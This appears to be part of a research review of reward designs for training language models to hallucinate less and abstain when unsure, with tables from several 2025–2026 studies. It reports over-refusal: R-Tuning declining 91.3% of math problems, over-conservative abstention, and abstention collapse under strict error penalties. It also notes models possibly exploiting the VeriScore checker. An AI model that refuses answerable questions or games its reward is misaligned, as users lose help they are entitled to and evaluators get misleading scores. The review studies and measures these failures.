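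A more direct remedy is to penalize omissions. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the starting model answer each training question eight times, check its claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones as a checklist. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer covers, so leaving out a listed claim lowers the reward. Because the list contains only claims the model has already gotten right, the reward doesn't encourage guessing at facts beyond its knowledge. Li and colleagues report that training on FActScore alone consistently raised precision but lowered recall, and that their reward balanced the two better.

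### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose comparison of reasoning models appeared earlier, designed a reward with three parts for training Llama 3.1 8B:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

- *F*/(*T* + 1) is close to precision, with *F* supported claims out of *T* in total, as counted by VeriScore.
- *λ* log(1 + *F*) rewards detail. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the last.
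- *W* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. This part is meant to keep answers relevant.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on the most precise of its own ten answers to each question. That alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% and cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. They then tried several weights for the detail and relevance terms. The results are averages over six sets of questions, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer to the original's.

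| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
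| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper, a precision reward teaches models to write much less, but the model trained only on precision made more supported claims than the original model. This may be partly because the reward adds 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With this addition, a response with one true claim out of one scores 0.50, while a response with ten out of ten scores 0.91. In the six-claim example, this smoothed reward is highest at four claims instead of one.

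The precision-only model instead included true statements that were less relevant to the question, and adding the detail term made this worse. A reader who saw only precision and supported claims would choose the precision-and-detail model, whose answers did worst when GPT-4o judged them. Some of the difference between the two models may be chance rather than an effect of the detail term, because at *λ* = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, the same as a quarter-point gain in precision.

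The main model's training reward uses precision and relevance, with no detail term. Compared with the original, the model made 5.5 more supported claims per answer and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. This looks like intervention A in the worked example. The model learned from its own answers and their scores, not from reference texts, so the additional true claims probably came from knowledge it already had but used badly. No human checked the results, and the training reward and the final test both relied on versions of VeriScore, so some of the gain could reflect what VeriScore happens to accept.

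### Binary RAR

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer receives 1 if a check finds no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

1. For each training question, save up to ten relevant web pages in advance.
2. When the model answers, pick the eight passages from those pages that best match the answer.
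3. Have a larger model, Qwen3-32B, read the answer and the passages together and look for contradictions.
4. Give 1 or 0, and apply the KL penalty.

Saying "I don't know" also earns a reward of 1, so only the KL penalty favors answering over declining. For a penalty of strength *β*, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With *β* at 0.001, this removes contradicted answers almost entirely and keeps the rest in their original proportions. If the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% and declines 10%, the ideal trained model answers correctly 75% of the time and declines 25%.

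For long answers, the same solution favors brevity, since a short text is more likely to be free of errors. In practice the strength of the penalty also mattered. At 0.001 the model in one test learned to give overly short, uninformative answers, and at 0.003 it didn't. (The main 8B model used the lower value and the 4B model the higher one, so that test presumably used the 4B model.)

The paper gives two starting hallucination rates for long answers, both measured as the share of claims that were wrong. The 76.2% in its introduction is for biographies alone, and it fell to 45.8%. The 61.9% given elsewhere is the average of biographies and a second set of questions, and it fell to 37.5%. The abstract also reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on two sets of short questions, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions were 62% and 43%.

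#### Better selection or better knowledge?

After training, Qwen3-8B's average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Removing 16.4 claims at random would have eliminated about 4.8 correct ones, rather than 0.2. This is almost exactly intervention B. Stopping early is an unlikely explanation, because the original model would have had to put nearly all its correct claims in the first 45% of each biography. But the averages don't show whether the trained model dropped doubtful claims within each biography or mostly declined to write about obscure people.

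The short questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Averaged over the two, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. In the table, the shares of right answers and of questions the original model declined are calculated from the published figures. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to give its best guess.

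| Qwen3-8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when forced to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, original | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 20.2% |
| PopQA, Binary RAR | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 20.6% |
| GPQA, original | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 48.2% |
| GPQA, Binary RAR | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 48.8% |

Accuracy barely changed when the model was forced to guess, so the training neither added nor destroyed much knowledge. The improvement came from the model choosing which answers to withhold. Assuming that forcing it to guess didn't change its other answers, only about 5% of the answers it withheld on PopQA would have been right, compared with 40% of the ones it gave. On GPQA, the figures are 17% and 61%.

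The experiment doesn't show whether the original model could have done as well with a confidence filter. If the filter let through the same share of PopQA answers as the trained model gave, 22% would be correct if it chose at random and 46% if it chose perfectly, compared with 40% for Binary RAR. On GPQA, the limits are 49% and 67%, and Binary RAR reached 61%. A filter could therefore beat the training by only about five or six points, but a good one might match it.

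Chen, Asai and colleagues also report that Binary RAR kept the model useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the original model scored 54.7, the Binary RAR model 53.9 and the model trained on VeriScore alone 42.2. They planned to stop training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test, which gave the method some protection against large losses. The low VeriScore result is consistent with the precision-only run above, but it doesn't show how the version with a relevance term would perform. Wang and colleagues tried both all-or-nothing and graded rewards and found slightly higher claim precision with the graded one, so an all-or-nothing reward isn't always better.

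### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The reward is therefore the correct-minus-incorrect score, with the same 50% threshold for answering. The paper compares it with a reward that gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers.

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If a model answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know", the two-level reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. TruthRL's reward gives the refusal 0 instead, which makes it more likely next time. If the group contains one right answer, one refusal and two wrong answers, TruthRL's average reward is −0.25, so training still encourages the refusal. It discourages refusal only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

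They trained two small open models on one question set, CRAG, and tested them on four. The table gives the average shares of all questions answered correctly and wrongly, with and without retrieved documents.

| Model and setting | Original: right / wrong | Two-level reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
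| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

The two-level reward produced the most right answers in every row and almost eliminated refusals. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly found that Tülu, a family of open models, became worse at abstaining after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math. TruthRL produced fewer errors but also fewer right answers. For Llama with documents, it had 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than the two-level reward and 7.8 points fewer right ones. That result is better for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about a quarter as bad as a right answer is good.

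Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing, using Llama on CRAG with documents provided. The shares of right answers here are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for not answering works best, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that a reward of 0 trains for. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by 1.1 points and wrong ones by 7.5. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by only 3.6, so the second increase suits a reader who minds an error at least 1.7 times as much as they value a right answer.

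### Refusing questions the model could answer

A user pays for abstention training in questions that the model used to get right and now declines. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed a way to measure this by comparing a model's answers before and after training:

- **Over-conservativeness** is the share of questions answered correctly before training that the trained model declines.
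- **Prudence** is the share declined among questions that the model got right neither before nor after training.
- **Honesty** is the average of prudence and 1 minus over-conservativeness.

A model that either always or never declines to answer has an honesty score of 50%. Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of training, and a prompt that permitted refusals, on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. Before these changes, the model answered 73.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly and declined none, so the scores can be converted into numbers of questions.

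| Method | Over-conservativeness | Prudence | Honesty | Formerly right, now declined (per 100 questions) | Formerly wrong, now declined (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.5% | 33.8% | 60.6% | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Absolute | 9.9% | 47.7% | 68.9% | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Confidence-Verb | 10.7% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 15.5 |
| Multisample | 15.9% | 67.7% | 75.9% | 11.7 | 17.8 |

The prompt raised the honesty score by more than ten points, even though it led the model to withhold at least as many right answers as wrong ones. This can happen because the score gives equal weight to the share of right answers withheld and the share of wrong answers withheld, while the model originally had almost three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Some of the withheld right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the over-conservativeness measure somewhat overstates the harm.

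The training examples help explain why Multisample was the most cautious. All the training methods started from ten answers to each question. Absolute taught the model to answer if at least one of the ten was right. Multisample kept the right answers and replaced each wrong one with a refusal, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten still produced one example of a refusal. On a different set of questions, Multisample's over-conservativeness rose to 24.4%.

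Refusals can also spread to unrelated tasks. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with R-Tuning, using "I don't know" as the target for questions it had failed 256 times in a row. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, then fell from 83.0% to 2.4% because it declined 91.3% of the problems. A model trained with TruthRL on the same factual questions declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. An evaluation limited to factual questions would have missed R-Tuning's failure.

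The opposite can happen too. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to admit ignorance. When they tested it without the instruction, it declined none of the unanswerable questions.

### When a model stops answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stricter penalty for errors can make a model decline nearly every question, including ones it can answer, instead of declining only those it is less sure about.

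Suppose half of the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and an error loses 4. On average, answering an easy question earns 0.75 and answering a hard one loses 3.0. A model that answers everything therefore averages −1.125, one that answers only the easy questions averages 0.375, and one that declines everything gets 0. If training first changes the model's general willingness to answer, the large losses on hard questions make it answer fewer easy questions too. The average reward still rises from −1.125 toward 0, so the model appears to be improving while it declines more questions it would probably get right.

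The KL penalty ought to pull the model back. Let *P* be the probability that the model answers, *v* the log odds of answering, *v*₀ their starting value and *m* the average score from answering. The two forces on *v* are

push from the reward = *P*(1 − *P*) × *m*

pull toward the starting model = *βP*(1 − *P*) × (*v*₀ − *v*)

The gradients from the rewards for easy questions and from the KL penalty both contain the factor *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.09 when the model answers 90% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. Once the model almost never answers, neither the rewards nor the penalty can change how often it answers by much.

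Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a setup in which the model's first word committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, then recovered after more than 6,000.

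GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. It usually divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so if one response is an answer and the rest are refusals, a wrong answer gets the same weight whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only above 82% confidence, but here the threshold falls to 50%.

The collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose points overall and the model can't freely vary its willingness to answer from one question to the next. Che and colleagues chose questions that met the first condition and tested only one model family. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem partly because its penalty is only 1 and its training questions may not meet that condition. Consistent with this, the original Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong when given documents. But without documents,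 both of TruthRL's starting models got more wrong than right, and after training they still answered 55% and 34% of the CRAG questions. However, Zhang and colleagues found that changing TruthRL's reward for refusing barely changed its answer rate in their own tests.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then withhold low-confidence answers only when the system is in use. The reward combines a Brier score for the confidence with a bonus for being right, since a model can get a good Brier score without answering correctly. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, and improved the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22. A probe read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that the model can put its confidence into words.

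### Training that adds correct answers

Withholding answers cannot raise the share of *all* questions that a model gets right. If that share rises while the model answers fewer questions, the training must have improved some answers.

Wang and colleagues' short-answer training passes this test on TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, MiMo-7B answered 74% of the questions, down from 98%, but its right answers rose from 36.5% to 45.9% of all questions and its wrong answers fell from 61.5% to 27.9%. Qwen3-4B improved similarly. In MiMo-7B's first 40 training steps, wrong answers fell steeply while right answers rose only slightly, and most of the gain in right answers came later. Anyone who stopped the training at step 40 would have concluded that it mainly teaches refusal.

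But the gain mostly did not carry over to SimpleQA, where right answers rose from 1.9% to 2.2% for MiMo-7B and fell from 2.7% to 1.8% for Qwen3-4B. The training and test questions both came from TriviaQA, and the test required a direct match with the reference answer, so the models may have partly learned to phrase answers in the expected form.

TruthRL's clearest gain came when Llama had documents. Llama gave more right answers on all four sets of questions, including the three it had not trained on, which suggests that it became better at using documents in general. Without documents, its share of right answers fell slightly on average. With documents, the two-level reward raised the accuracy of the answers Llama gave from 41% to 52%. Without them, that accuracy fell from 38% to 37%, so the extra right answers in the table for that setting came from attempting more questions.

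A model's answers can improve even when its total score falls, because refusals lower that score. In Zhang and colleagues' matched comparison, TruthRL gave better answers in every case, including those without documents.
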